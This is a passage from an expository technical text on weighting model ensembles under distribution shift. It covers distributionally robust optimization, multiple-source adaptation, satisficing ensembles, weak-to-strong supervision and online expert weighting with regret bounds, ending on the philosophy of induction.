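At least one trained ensemble did better than the untrained median each season, but it was not the same one every season. After two seasons, the six-week median had the best record of these methods, but in the third it did worse than giving every team equal weight. The two-week mean was best in the third season, but its first-season results would have led a forecaster to reject it. Picking the best method after seeing the results overstates what a forecaster could have achieved. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short periods may work better when an epidemic changes quickly and longer ones when it is stable, but three seasons are too few to establish this. They recommend keeping the untrained median for now while testing methods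 that start with equal weights and adjust them as outcomes arrive.

### Testing on later periods and left-out sources

A random split puts cases from the same weeks, hospitals or datasets into both the training and the test set, so the test measures performance under P and can make a shared bias look harmless. Before deployment, a builder should also test the ensemble on data from periods later than all of its training data and on data from sources not used in training.

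For the test on later periods, the builder has to fix the models, the weights and the combining method before the test period begins, using only the data available at the time. Health authorities often revised COVID-19 counts weeks later, and Ray and colleagues warn that weights fitted to revised counts can look much better than they would have been in real use. If outcomes take three months to arrive, the training data have to end at least three months before the first test prediction.

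To test on new sources, the builder leaves out one hospital, region or dataset at a time and repeats every step that used outcomes, including rescaling confidence and choosing features. The builder should compare each result with that of an equally weighted average and that of the single model that looked best on the training data. Comparing the error of the average with the mean error of its members also shows how much error averaging removes. In the earlier calculation, it removed 72% without a shared bias and 36% with one. A similar drop from a random split to a left-out source suggests that the members have begun to fail together.

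Results should be reported separately for each source, since a good average can hide one very bad result. The average is also imprecise when there are few sources. RouterBench has 34,771 questions but only seven sources. Even if these sources were drawn independently from all those a router might encounter, Hoeffding's inequality would give a fixed router's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, a margin of √(ln 20 / 14) = 0.46 at 95% confidence. These tests reveal only changes that already occur somewhere in the data. If waterbirds appear on water in every period and from every source, an ensemble that relies on the background will pass every test.

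## Choosing weights for a range of possible shifts

A builder who has to fix an ensemble's weights before deployment can choose them for many possible deployment distributions at once. In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the builder first decides which deployment distributions to guard against. These form the uncertainty set. The builder then looks for the weights w that minimize

the highest expected loss of the ensemble under any Q in the uncertainty set.

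Suppose cases belong to two classes, which make up 90% and 10% of a reference sample. Model A has an average loss of 0.05 on the first class and 0.60 on the second, and model B has an average loss of 0.25 on both. Under a label shift, only the class frequencies change, so these losses stay the same. If the second class makes up a share q of deployment cases, A's expected loss is 0.05 + 0.55q, while B's is always 0.25. A's expected loss is 0.105 at the reference frequencies and stays below B's until q reaches 0.20/0.55, or about 36%.

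To protect against every possible mix of the two classes, DRO chooses B because its highest loss is 0.25, compared with 0.60 for A. If the class frequencies then stay as they were, the loss is 0.25 instead of the 0.105 that A would have given.

### How the choice depends on the uncertainty set

A common uncertainty set is a divergence ball, which contains every distribution whose divergence from the reference is at most some radius. The table compares two Kullback–Leibler divergence balls with other sets.

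| Uncertainty set | Highest share of the second class | A's highest loss | B's highest loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference frequencies only | 10% | 0.105 | 0.25 | A |
| Ball of radius 0.1 | 26% | 0.19 | 0.25 | A |
| Second class between 5% and 30% | 30% | 0.215 | 0.25 | A |
| Ball of radius 0.5 | 49% | 0.32 | 0.25 | B |
| Every mix | 100% | 0.60 | 0.25 | B |

The choice switches from A to B at a radius of about 0.25. The builder cannot tell from the reference sample whether to use a radius of 0.2 or 0.3, and few people have an intuition for what either number means. A range such as "between 5% and 30%" is easier to justify because it can come from past records or from someone who knows the field.

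Even when the models are combined, the best choice in this example still switches abruptly from one to the other. If the ensemble follows A in a random share w of cases and B in the rest, its highest loss is 0.25 + w·(0.55q − 0.20), where q is now the highest share in the set. The best w is therefore 1 when q is below 36% and 0 when it is above. With a loss such as squared error, averaging the models' predictions can do somewhat better than choosing between them at random, but the radius still largely determines the weights.

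A ball can also be the wrong shape for the expected shifts. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) compares a ball around the training distribution with sets that use the structure of a covariate or label shift. In its example, the ball has to be very large to contain the test distribution, and the solution becomes more conservative as the shift grows. A large ball around the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes also contains many concept shifts, so a builder who expects only a new mix of inputs gets a more conservative solution because it protects against changes they don't expect.

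### When the worst case consists of noise

If the builder knows which groups may become more common, the uncertainty set can contain all mixtures of those groups. A mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it is highest when every case comes from the group with the highest loss. Group DRO, a widely used method, therefore minimizes the highest group loss.

The groups are often unknown. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong note in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts* that privacy concerns can prevent a builder from recording them. Their method instead protects every subpopulation above a minimum size. How well this works depends on whether a subpopulation can be any set of cases or must be defined by inputs alone.

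The two camera systems from earlier show the difference. On the training data, where 5% of images show night scenes, system A errs on 3.9% of images and system B on 6.2%, and both err more often at night. Suppose the minimum size is 10% of all cases. If any collection of cases counts, the worst collection of that size for each system contains all its errors, which gives error rates of 39% for A and 62% for B. Both rates are ten times those on the training data, so DRO selects A, as would a builder who ignored shifts.

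Now suppose that a subpopulation can depend only on the inputs, and that nothing about an image except whether it was taken by day or at night predicts whether a system will err. The worst subpopulation then contains all the night images and an equal number of daytime ones. This mix matches the earlier deployment distribution, on which A's error rate is 21% and B's is 8%, so DRO correctly chooses B.

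Duchi and colleagues call the first version joint DRO and the second marginal DRO. They illustrate the problem with a line through the origin that has to fit two groups. The larger group has noisy outcomes, and the smaller one follows a different pattern without noise. Ordinary fitting follows the larger group. Joint DRO also concentrates on that group, because the noisy outcomes produce the largest individual losses. Marginal DRO compares average losses at each input, where the noise largely cancels, and finds a line that suits both groups.

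The builder usually sees only one outcome per input and so cannot observe the average loss for that input. Duchi and colleagues suggest asking several people to label the same case where possible. Otherwise, they assume that the average loss changes smoothly from one input to the next. Their guarantee for this approach improves very slowly with more data when inputs have many features, but in their experiments on text similarity and criminal recidivism, the method did well on difficult subpopulations that were not specified during training.

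Other work supports the objection that DRO without further assumptions protects against the wrong shifts. In experiments in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), a method that could reweight individual cases freely performed poorly, possibly because it was too sensitive to outliers. A version restricted to a specified structure had significantly lower worst-case losses for shifts with that structure. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2023) criticizes sets in which every data point can take its worst value at the same time. It instead gives all data points a shared budget for changes, and some changes use more of it than others.

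All these replies make DRO less cautious by assuming more about the shift, and the assumptions can be wrong. Marginal DRO assumes that the relation between input and outcome stays the same. In the recidivism example, Duchi and colleagues point out that this relation may differ between groups if the data omit income or location. They also give upper bounds on the worst-case loss that allow for unrecorded variables, but the bounds loosen as those variables matter more.

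### Mixtures of the training sources

A builder with data from several sources, such as different hospitals, can guard against every mixture of them. Fixed weights can fail badly here, so Mansour and colleagues' rule weights each source's model by the probability that the input came from that source. That probability depends on how common each source is in deployment, which the builder may not know.

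Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, show that one set of weights can still work for all mixtures. At input x, model k gets a weight proportional to

z_k · D_k(x),

where D_k(x) is the frequency of x in source k and the numbers z_k add up to 1. (A small constant prevents division by zero.) Suppose that each model's loss on its own source is at most ε, and that the relation between input and outcome is the same everywhere. The argument then has three steps:

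1. If the sources occur in deployment with exactly the shares z_k, the ensemble's loss is at most ε. This holds for any convex loss, such as squared error.
2. There is a choice of z for which the ensemble's loss on each single source is at most δ above its loss on the mixture with shares z, for any δ > 0. Its loss on every source is therefore at most ε + δ.
3. The loss on a mixture is an average of the losses on the sources, so it is at most ε + δ for every mixture.

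The shares z serve to balance the losses, so they need not match the mix of sources expected in deployment. They affect the ensemble's prediction only for inputs that more than one source could have produced. For any other input, the ensemble uses the prediction of the model from that input's source.

Mansour and colleagues proved that a suitable z exists but gave no method for finding it. Hoffman and colleagues' method searches for shares that make the losses equal. The search may stop at a solution that is not the best, but the builder can check for this by comparing the losses on the sources. *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) reports that, on a sentiment dataset with four domains, the rule was more robust across test mixtures than each domain's own model, an equally weighted average and a reweighting method.

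The rule needs the frequency of each input in each source, which is hard to estimate for images or text. The guarantee weakens as these estimates get worse, and also if the sources differ in how outcomes depend on inputs. In the latter case, one version of the bound for numerical predictions replaces ε with √(εM) times a factor of at least 1, where M is the largest possible loss. With ε = 0.01 and M = 1, the limit rises from 0.01 to at least 0.1. Hoffman and colleagues give a family of such bounds, and others in it stay closer to ε when the sources differ only slightly.

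Deployment data may also not be a mixture of the sources. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh tested such a case in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Renyi Divergence* (2012). One source is spread equally over clusters 1, 2 and 3, another over clusters 1, 3 and 4, and deployment over all four. Every mixture of the two sources puts a third of its cases in cluster 1 and a third in cluster 3, so none matches deployment. But no input is more than 1.5 times as common in deployment as in an even mixture of the sources, so a rule with loss ε on that mixture has a loss of at most 1.5ε in deployment. In the experiment, the rule chose the appropriate model for each cluster.

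### The same idea for language models

*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2026) extends this approach to models that generate text. Each of p models is trained on one source and assigns a probability to every possible text. A gate, a small additional network, sets each model's weight for each text. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source's distribution and the ensemble's.

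Cortes and colleagues first show how much fixed weights increase the loss when the sources have no texts in common. Only model k gives any probability to texts from source k, so a weight of w_k multiplies that probability by w_k and adds ln(1/w_k) to the loss. The weights must add up to 1, so with three equally good models, at least one has a weight of ⅓ or less. The highest loss is therefore at least ε + ln 3, or about ε + 1.10.

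They then prove an upper bound on the loss that some gate can achieve for every mixture, and conclude that with fully separate, balanced sources its highest loss is no more than that of the worst single model. The bound supports this for an even mixture but not for a single source. The gated ensemble's probabilities also sum to 1 across the three sources, so at least one source gets ⅓ or less, and the loss there is at least ln 3 with any gate. For equally good models on separate sources, equal fixed weights achieve the same bound as the gate. A classifier can avoid the ln 3 minimum because it receives the input and only has to predict the outcome, while a generative model also has to predict which texts will occur.

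The added loss is small for long texts, since 1.10 spread over 500 tokens (words or parts of words) is about 0.002 per token. The differences between methods in experiments were larger. Cortes and colleagues trained three small models on Wikipedia, computer code and educational web pages, and compared the gated ensemble with single models of about the same total size, roughly 20 million parameters. Averaged over five random starts, the loss per token was 4.994 for the ensemble, 5.133 for a single model trained on all the data, and 5.080 for a standard mixture-of-experts model, which uses only selected parts of itself for each token. When the data split also varied, the ensemble still had the lowest average loss, at 5.087 compared with 5.306 for the model trained on all the data and 5.245 for the mixture-of-experts model, but the results varied by about as much as the differences between the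 methods.

In an artificial test with two contradictory rules, counting up and counting down, the gate beat even models trained on the exact test mixture when each rule made up 30% to 70% of cases, but did worse than them outside that range. These gains seem more likely to come from separate training, which keeps conflicting data apart, than from the guarantee. The proof that training finds the robust gate does not cover neural-network gates like those in the experiments.

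### Using relations among the sources

Protecting against every mixture of the sources may still be too cautious if some mixtures are implausible. In *Structure-informed Risk Minimization for Robust Ensemble Learning*, Qiao, Chen and Peng (2025) choose ensemble weights with an uncertainty set that depends on both a divergence and how the training distributions relate to each other. The set is meant to leave out unlikely worst cases, and the method needs no deployment data. It builds on Qiao and Peng's earlier *Graph-Relational Distributionally Robust Optimization*, which represents the distributions as a network and can use connections that are only partly known.

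Qiao and colleagues report that their method performs better under shift than existing ways of weighting ensembles. The relations among past sources are informative only if future shifts follow them. A network of hospitals may show which patient populations resemble each other, but not that all the hospitals will buy a new scanner in the same year.

Some structured sets also remove the need to choose a radius. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) studies sets in which both the mix of inputs and the process that produces the labels are uncertain, and shows that optimizing over them reduces to comparing a finite number of cases. The two-class example is a simple instance of this, because the highest loss always occurs at one end of the 5% to 30% range.

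### An acceptable loss instead of a radius

Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, start from a different question. The builder names an acceptable loss τ for the reference distribution. Ensembles with a higher loss there are inadmissible. Among the others, the method chooses the one whose loss can grow most slowly as the class frequencies move away from the reference. This rate is the ensemble's fragility, the smallest κ ≥ 0 for which

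loss under Q ≤ τ + κ · (divergence of Q from the reference)

holds for every Q. There is no uncertainty set to choose, because the inequality covers all class frequencies and allows more loss for larger shifts.

In the two-class example, let τ be 0.20. B is inadmissible because its loss is 0.25. To find A's fragility, consider the quantity "loss minus κ times divergence", whose maximum over all Q must not exceed τ. The maximum occurs when the frequency of each class is multiplied by e^(loss/κ) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Setting it equal to τ gives

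0.20 = κ · ln(0.9·e^(0.05/κ) + 0.1·e^(0.60/κ)),

and the solution is κ ≈ 0.245. At equal class frequencies, the divergence from the reference is 0.511, so the certificate limits A's loss to 0.20 + 0.245 · 0.511 ≈ 0.325. A's actual loss there is (0.05 + 0.60)/2 = 0.325. The two agree because the Q that determines κ has 51% of cases in the second class. Elsewhere the certificate is looser. When all cases belong to the second class, it allows a loss of 0.76, while A's actual loss is 0.60.

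An ensemble can be less fragile than A. If it uses A's prediction in a random 60% of cases and B's in the rest, its losses on the two classes are 0.13 and 0.46. Its loss at the reference is 0.163, which is still acceptable, and its fragility is about 0.20. DRO would never choose this ensemble, because in this example DRO always puts full weight on either A or B.

With τ = 0.30, B is admissible and has a fragility of zero, because its loss never exceeds 0.30. A's fragility is about 0.14. An ensemble that follows A in a tenth of cases also has zero fragility, because its losses of 0.23 and 0.285 are always acceptable. Its loss at the reference is lower than B's. When τ is high enough for several ensembles to have zero fragility, the builder needs a second criterion, such as the loss at the reference.

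The builder still has to choose one number, and it affects the weights as strongly as the radius does in DRO. This number is easier to choose than the radius because it has the same units as the loss. Someone who runs a fire alarm may be able to name an acceptable average cost per year, but is unlikely to know what Kullback–Leibler divergence to allow.

The Robust Satisficing Ensemble finds the weights iteratively. In each cycle, it calculates each class's loss under the current weights, finds κ, and shifts the class frequencies towards the classes with high losses, as described above. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under those frequencies, with a penalty on large steps. The loss is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the actual class and 0 for the others. Because this score is quadratic in the weights, the method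 needs only a few averages for each class and pair of models. Once the method has calculated these averages, the time per cycle does not depend on the number of cases.

### Tests of the Robust Satisficing Ensemble

Cetinkaya and colleagues combined eight language models with up to 24 billion parameters. In two tests, they created label shifts by increasing the share of the class on which the models were least accurate. SST-5 contains film reviews with five levels of sentiment, and TREC contains questions of six types. The table shows accuracy averaged over 20 random splits of the data.

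| Method | SST-5, no shift | SST-5, hardest class only | TREC, hardest class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights with the lowest average loss | 52.9% | 28.3% | 67.1% |
| Earlier robust satisficing method | 52.8% | 28.8% | 66.9% |
| Structure-informed Risk Minimization | 52.2% | 29.3% | 67.7% |
| Group DRO | 50.0% | 32.5% | 69.9% |
| Robust Satisficing Ensemble | 48.0% | 36.3% | 72.0% |

On SST-5, the new method was 8 percentage points more accurate than ordinary weights under the most extreme shift, but almost 5 points less accurate with no shift. It became more accurate than all the other methods once about 45% of the test cases were added examples of the hardest class. Averaged over all shift levels, it was only slightly more accurate than the best single model on SST-5 (40.3% against 39.9%), but clearly more accurate on TREC (74.1% against 71.3%).

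The choice of τ probably explains much of the lead. The earlier satisficing method also minimizes fragility, but Cetinkaya and colleagues set its acceptable loss only 10% above the lowest average loss. For their own method on SST-5, they set it 70% of the way from the average loss to the loss on the worst class. When they varied τ from 0.65 to 0.94, their method beat Group DRO under severe shift only at values above about 0.75. They also chose τ for each dataset, close to the highest value at which the calculation was stable, so it did not represent a loss that any user had called acceptable. They kept the competing methods at their published settings throughout.

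The comparison is also not quite fair to Structure-informed Risk Minimization. Qiao and colleagues designed the method for relations among different data sources, but Cetinkaya and colleagues built its network from the classes of a single dataset.

The theory behind the new method covers only label shift and assumes that each class's average loss stays the same. This was true in the SST-5 and TREC tests because the test cases came from the same pool. Two further tests used naturally occurring shifts. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the method reached 59.7% accuracy for the demographic group on which it did worst, compared with 57.7% for Group DRO. The other test used news headlines, with weights learned on those from 2012 to 2015 and tested on those from 2016 to 2018. The method's accuracy in the worst year was 77.2%, compared with 77.0% for the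 next-best methods. These results are encouraging, but the certificate does not apply to them because a class's average loss may change over time or between groups, as it could if business headlines in 2018 differ from those in 2013.

### Weighting weak supervisors

Ensemble weights also matter when the models' answers are used to train another model. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model learns from examples labeled by weaker ones. Researchers study this as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that the simple version of this method often fails under a distribution shift and can leave the strong model worse than its weak supervisors.

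The RAVEN method learns the weights of the weak models together with the parameters of the strong model. In tests on images, text and human preferences, it outperformed the alternatives by more than 30% under shift and did at least as well as existing methods without a shift. It gave more weight to the more accurate weak models. Such weights can limit the damage from a weak model that fails on the new data, but they cannot remove an error that all the weak models share.

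### When the training data leave the worst case open

DRO assumes that the builder can calculate the highest loss over the uncertainty set, at least approximately. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) studies cases where the training data do not determine this loss, because several explanations fit the data equally well and each implies a different worst case.

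For example, suppose that in training x has mean 0 and variance 1, and y equals x plus some noise. In one possible world x causes y, and in another a hidden factor causes both. Deployment adds an independent disturbance with a mean square of 3 to x, which shifts y by the same amount only in the first world. Model 1 predicts that y equals x, and model 2 always predicts 0. The table gives their mean squared errors, excluding unpredictable noise.

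| | Training | Deployment, x drives y | Deployment, hidden factor drives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

A builder who assumes the first explanation is right chooses model 1 and risks an error of 3. A builder who considers both explanations gives the models equal weights, which limits the error to 1, the lowest limit any weights can give. More training data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, but data from a second source in which something had disturbed x would.

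Kostin and colleagues define the worst-case robust risk as the highest loss over all permitted shifts and all explanations that fit the training data. They derive the smallest possible value of this risk, which is the best guarantee any method can give, for linear models with hidden common causes, where the builder knows a limit on the size and direction of future shifts. They prove that existing robust methods are suboptimal in this setting when deployment data shift in directions that never varied during training.

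Gene expression data showed a similar pattern. As more of the test data came from new environments, the gap between the existing methods' error and the best achievable error grew, while a method that allowed for several explanations generalized better. The proof of optimality holds only for the linear model. The ranking of methods also changed with how much the training data revealed about the shift, so a benchmark whose test shifts all resemble training shifts may favour the wrong method.

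## Combining predictors when outcomes are revealed after each prediction

A builder who learns each outcome soon after predicting it can adjust each expert's weight according to how well that expert has predicted so far, rather than fixing the weights in advance. The resulting guarantee holds for every sequence of data, however often the distribution shifts.

### The protocol and the meaning of regret

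There are N experts and T rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. The method gives each expert a weight, using only what happened in earlier rounds. The weights add up to 1.
2. The experts make their predictions, and the method either averages them or follows one of them.
3. The method learns the outcome, and each expert incurs a loss between 0 and 1.

The outcomes can be random, or an opponent who knows the method and its current weights can choose them. Such an opponent may be able to make every expert fail, so no method can promise a small total loss. It can only promise a small regret,

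regret = total loss of the method − total loss of the best fixed expert,

where the best fixed expert is the one with the lowest total over all T rounds. Nobody can tell which one that is until the end. If regret grows more slowly than T, the regret per round shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the method does about as well as if it had known the best expert from the start.

The obvious method is to follow whichever expert has the lowest total loss so far. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, notes that this often works well if the lead rarely changes, but an opponent can exploit it. Suppose expert A has a loss of 0 in the first round and expert B a loss of 0.5. In every later round, the current leader has a loss of 1 and the other expert a loss of 0. The two experts then take turns in the lead, and after 10,000 rounds each has a total loss of about 5,000.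 The method has a total loss of about 10,000, because it follows the leader and so has a loss of 1 in every round after the first.

### The exponential weights method

The exponential weights method, or Hedge, moves weight between experts gradually. In each round, expert i gets a weight proportional to

exp(−η · L_i),

where L_i is the expert's total loss so far and η is a learning rate that the builder chooses. All experts start with the same weight. With η = 0.043, an expert whose total is 50 higher than the leader's has 12% of the leader's weight, and one whose total is 100 higher has 1.4%.

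To bound the regret, let W be the sum of exp(−η · L_i) over all experts. It starts at N, since all totals are 0. Count the method's loss in a round as m, the weighted average of the experts' losses. During the round, W changes by a factor equal to the weighted average of exp(−η · loss). Hoeffding's lemma, the result behind the inequality used for the batch guarantee, limits this factor to exp(−ηm + η²/8) when losses lie between 0 and 1. After T rounds, therefore,

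W ≤ N · exp(−η · (method's total loss) + η²T/8).

All the terms in W are positive, so W is at least as large as the best expert's term:

W ≥ exp(−η · (best expert's total loss)).

Combining the two inequalities, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT/8.

The first term is large if the method learns too slowly, and the second if it reacts too strongly to single rounds. With η = √(8 ln N / T) the two are equal, and the bound becomes

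regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is 0.043 and the regret is at most 107, or 0.011 per round. With 1,000 experts, the bound rises only to 186. If the builder doesn't know T in advance, a learning rate that decreases over time gives a bound of the same order.

No method can do much better in general. Suppose the outcomes are coin flips and ten experts guess at random. Any method makes 5,000 errors on average in 10,000 rounds, but the luckiest of the ten experts makes only about 4,923 on average. Every method therefore has an expected regret of about 77, so none can guarantee less.

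Some losses allow far smaller bounds. If the method forecasts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and the loss is the squared error, Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, give a method whose total regret is at most (ln N)/2, regardless of the number of rounds. It keeps track of the sum over all experts of

exp(2 · (method's total loss − expert's total loss)),

which starts at N. Perdomo and Recht prove that there is always a forecast that prevents this sum from rising, whether the outcome turns out to be yes or no. Since no single term can then exceed N, twice the regret is at most ln N.

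The bound also depends on how the experts are weighted. An older rule, also covered by Sterkenburg, weights each expert in proportion to how much it has outperformed the method so far, and the resulting bound grows with √N instead of √(ln N).

| Bound on total regret after 10,000 rounds | 10 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights proportional to past regret | 316 | 3,162 |
| Hedge | 107 | 186 |
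| Perdomo and Recht's method, squared error only | 1.2 | 3.5 |

### Why the proof needs no distribution

The batch guarantee used the distribution P to connect the losses in the sample with the expected loss in deployment. The proof for Hedge only compares totals of losses that have occurred, so it doesn't need that connection. It does use Hoeffding's lemma, which is about averages over a probability distribution, but here that distribution consists of the weights on the experts. Hedge computes these weights itself, so they cannot shift unexpectedly.

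In the earlier example of two camera systems, suppose there are 10,000 deployment images, half of them night scenes. System A, which looks better on the training data, errs on 2,100 of them and system B on 800. If someone confirms after each image whether it showed a pedestrian, Hedge's expected number of errors exceeds system B's by at most 59, for a total of at most 859, whatever order the images arrive in. Hedge needs no uncertainty set or estimate of how common night scenes will be.

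### Committing to one expert

In the proof, the method's loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses. For numerical forecasts and a convex loss, such as squared error, the method can match or improve on this by taking the weighted average of the forecasts, because the loss of an average is never larger than the average of the losses. This doesn't work when the experts' recommendations can't be averaged, such as two different driving routes.

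A method that uses a fixed rule to choose which expert to follow in each round can be wrong every time. Suppose one expert always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1. An opponent who knows the rule can predict which expert the method will follow and choose the outcome opposite to that expert's prediction. Over T rounds, the method errs T times, while the better expert errs at most T/2 times.

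Drawing the expert at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, solves this problem. The opponent may know the weights but not the result of the draw, so the expected loss is again the weighted average of the experts' losses, and the bound of 107 applies to the expected regret. With 95% probability, luck in the draws adds no more than 122, so the regret over 10,000 rounds stays below 230.

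This argument fails if the outcome can depend on the draw. For example, if thousands of drivers follow the same recommendation, they may congest the recommended road. Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher who uses these theorems to defend induction, raises this objection to randomizing. He prefers a group of forecasters whose separate yes-or-no predictions average to the desired weights. Sterkenburg grants the objection but considers it simpler to let a single forecaster give probabilities.

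Averaging can have a large advantage even when committing to one expert is possible. In online logistic regression, the experts are all the linear rules up to a given size, each used to predict probabilities. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) cites a proof that any method restricted to predicting with one such rule at a time can have regret of order √T if large rules are allowed. A mixture of rules has regret that grows only with the logarithm of T.

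Such mixtures used to be too slow to compute. The earlier method for achieving the best-known guarantee had a worst-case running time that grew with the 37th power of the number of rounds. Di Gennaro and colleagues reduce this to the fifth power by using exponential weights with a different starting distribution over the rules. For 100 rounds, ignoring other factors, this reduces the number of steps from 10⁷⁴ to 10¹⁰. A short list of finished models avoids the problem because updating the weights takes only one multiplication per model.

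### What the guarantee leaves out

Hedge's error guarantee is relative to the best expert in the pool. If the best of ten experts errs in 40% of 10,000 rounds, the guarantee is only that Hedge's expected error rate will be at most about 41%. Perdomo and Recht stress that such a method is only as good as the experts it competes with, and that nobody can guarantee in advance that any of them will fit the data.

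The builder can set a stronger benchmark by adding experts. Suppose no model does well everywhere, but some do well in region R1 and others in R2. With ten models, there are 100 ways to assign one model to each region. If each assignment becomes an expert, the regret bound rises from 107 to 152, but regret is now measured against the best assignment. Low regret doesn't make the self-assessed payoffs correct, so guarantees for decisions and on chosen events need further work.

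Hedge also needs the outcomes to update its weights. If a manufacturer never receives data back from a device, the ensemble keeps the equal weights it started with. Even when outcomes arrive, there may be too few. For an epidemic season with 30 weekly forecasts from each of 20 teams, the regret bound is 6.7 in total, or 0.22 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. This is too loose to show that weights based on past performance will do better than equal weights.

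Finally, the guarantee covers the total over all rounds, so Hedge can still perform badly for a stretch. Suppose the camera receives all 5,000 daytime images first and then all 5,000 night images. After the daytime images, A has made 200 fewer errors than B and has 99% of the weight. B needs about 670 night images to catch up, and during that time Hedge errs on about 36% of images, compared with 10% for B. Over all 10,000 images, Hedge still makes about 830 errors, so its regret is 30, within the bound of 59. Following A by day and B at night would have led to 600 errors, but competing with a best expert that changes over time requires other methods.

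Perdomo and Recht give an extreme example of how uninformative an average success rate can be. Suppose a method must announce an upper limit before each outcome, and the limits should hold in 90% of rounds. It can announce the highest possible value whenever its success rate so far is 90% or less, and the lowest possible value otherwise. Its success rate approaches 90%, even though it never looks at the data and none of its limits give the user any information.

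### Are worst-case methods too cautious?

Perdomo and Recht argue that a method designed to withstand an opponent is still useful when the data are random draws from one distribution, because online-to-batch conversion turns any online method into a fixed predictor. The builder runs the online method once through n past cases, producing rules f₁ to f_n, where f_t is the rule the method used in round t. The builder then picks one of these rules at random for deployment.

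The rule f_t depends only on the cases before round t. If the cases are independent draws from P, its loss in round t is therefore a fair test, equal on average to its expected loss under P. Averaging over all rounds gives

expected loss of the chosen rule
= expected average loss of the online method
≤ expected loss of the best expert + (regret bound)/n.

For 10 experts and 10,000 cases, the predictor's expected loss exceeds the best expert's by at most 0.011. A learner who assumes the data are random can pick the expert with the lowest sample loss and use Hoeffding's lemma to bound the expected excess. With N experts and n cases, that bound is √(ln N / 2n), which is also 0.011 here. By this standard, the guarantee against an opponent is as strong as the one for random data. For squared error, the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and Perdomo and Recht point out that no method can achieve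 a faster rate even with random data.

Methods with equal bounds can still perform differently on easy data. Suppose one of ten experts has a loss 0.1 lower than the others in every round. Following the leader finds this expert after one round and has a regret of at most 0.1. Hedge with η = 0.043 has a regret of about 54, because a learning rate suited to the worst case shifts weight away from the other experts slowly. Some methods avoid much of this regret by following the leader while that works and hedging otherwise. The criticism that online methods are too cautious therefore applies more to the worst-case learning rate than to the methods in general.

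Once the builder picks f_t and stops updating, the converted predictor loses the online method's protection. Its guarantee then assumes that Q equals P, as any other batch guarantee does.

### Rules that can be learned only from random data

The equal bounds hold for a finite pool of experts. With infinitely many, learning from arbitrary sequences can be impossible even when learning from random data is easy. The standard example is the threshold rules from earlier, which predict 1 below a cut and 0 at or above it.

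Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and a single cutoff classifies every input correctly. After 10,000 cases, the gap in which that cutoff can lie averages about 0.0002, so a learner that places its cutoff anywhere in that gap misclassifies at most about 0.02% of new cases on average.

An opponent who chooses the inputs and outcomes can make the same learner err every time. The first input is 0.5. If the learner predicts 1, the outcome is 0, so the true cut must be at 0.5 or below. If the learner predicts 0, the outcome is 1, so the true cut must be above 0.5. The next input is the middle of the remaining range, and the outcome is again the opposite of the prediction. After T rounds the learner has made T errors, yet some cut still fits every case. If the learner randomizes its predictions, the opponent can choose each outcome by a coin flip. The learner then errs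 in half of the rounds on average, and some cut still fits every case.

To do this, the opponent needs inputs with more and more decimal places. After 50 rounds, neighbouring inputs differ by about 10⁻¹⁵. If inputs have only three decimal places, there are about 1,000 distinct cuts, and running Hedge with each cut as an expert gives a regret of at most 186 over 10,000 rounds.

A limit on how concentrated the inputs can be also helps. Suppose each input comes from a distribution that may change every round but never makes any input more than ten times as common as an even spread would. The builder can use 100,000 evenly spaced cuts as experts, for a regret of at most 240 against the best of them. The best possible cut differs from the nearest expert only on inputs that fall in the gap between them. In 10,000 rounds, any such gap receives at most one input on average and almost certainly fewer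 than ten, so the regret against the best possible cut almost certainly stays below 250. Like the bounded density ratio, this condition lies between assuming a fixed distribution and assuming nothing.

This problem arises when a builder wants to learn a new rule, or a new way of choosing between models, from the sequence, rather than combine a fixed list of finished models.

### Hume's problem

Philosophers have also applied the regret bound to David Hume's question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. The past success of such expectations cannot justify them, because that argument assumes that past success is a guide to the future.

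In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach tried to show that induction succeeds if any method does. His inductive rule estimates the long-run frequency of an event by its frequency so far. If there is a stable long-run frequency, the rule's estimates will converge to it, and if there is none, he argued, no method can succeed. But a sequence without a stable frequency can still have a pattern that another method predicts perfectly. *In Search for Optimal Methods* gives clairvoyance as an example of such a method, since nobody can rule it out in advance.

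In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz (2024) applies induction to methods instead of events. His argument has two steps. The first is a mathematical result that meta-induction, which weights the accessible methods (those whose predictions and records are available) by their past success, is optimal among them in the long run, whatever the future brings. If a clairvoyant in the pool keeps being right, meta-induction will follow the clairvoyant. The second step is the empirical claim that ordinary induction from past events has had the best record so far, so meta-induction now supports using it. The argument isn't circular because the first step doesn't assume that the future resembles the past.

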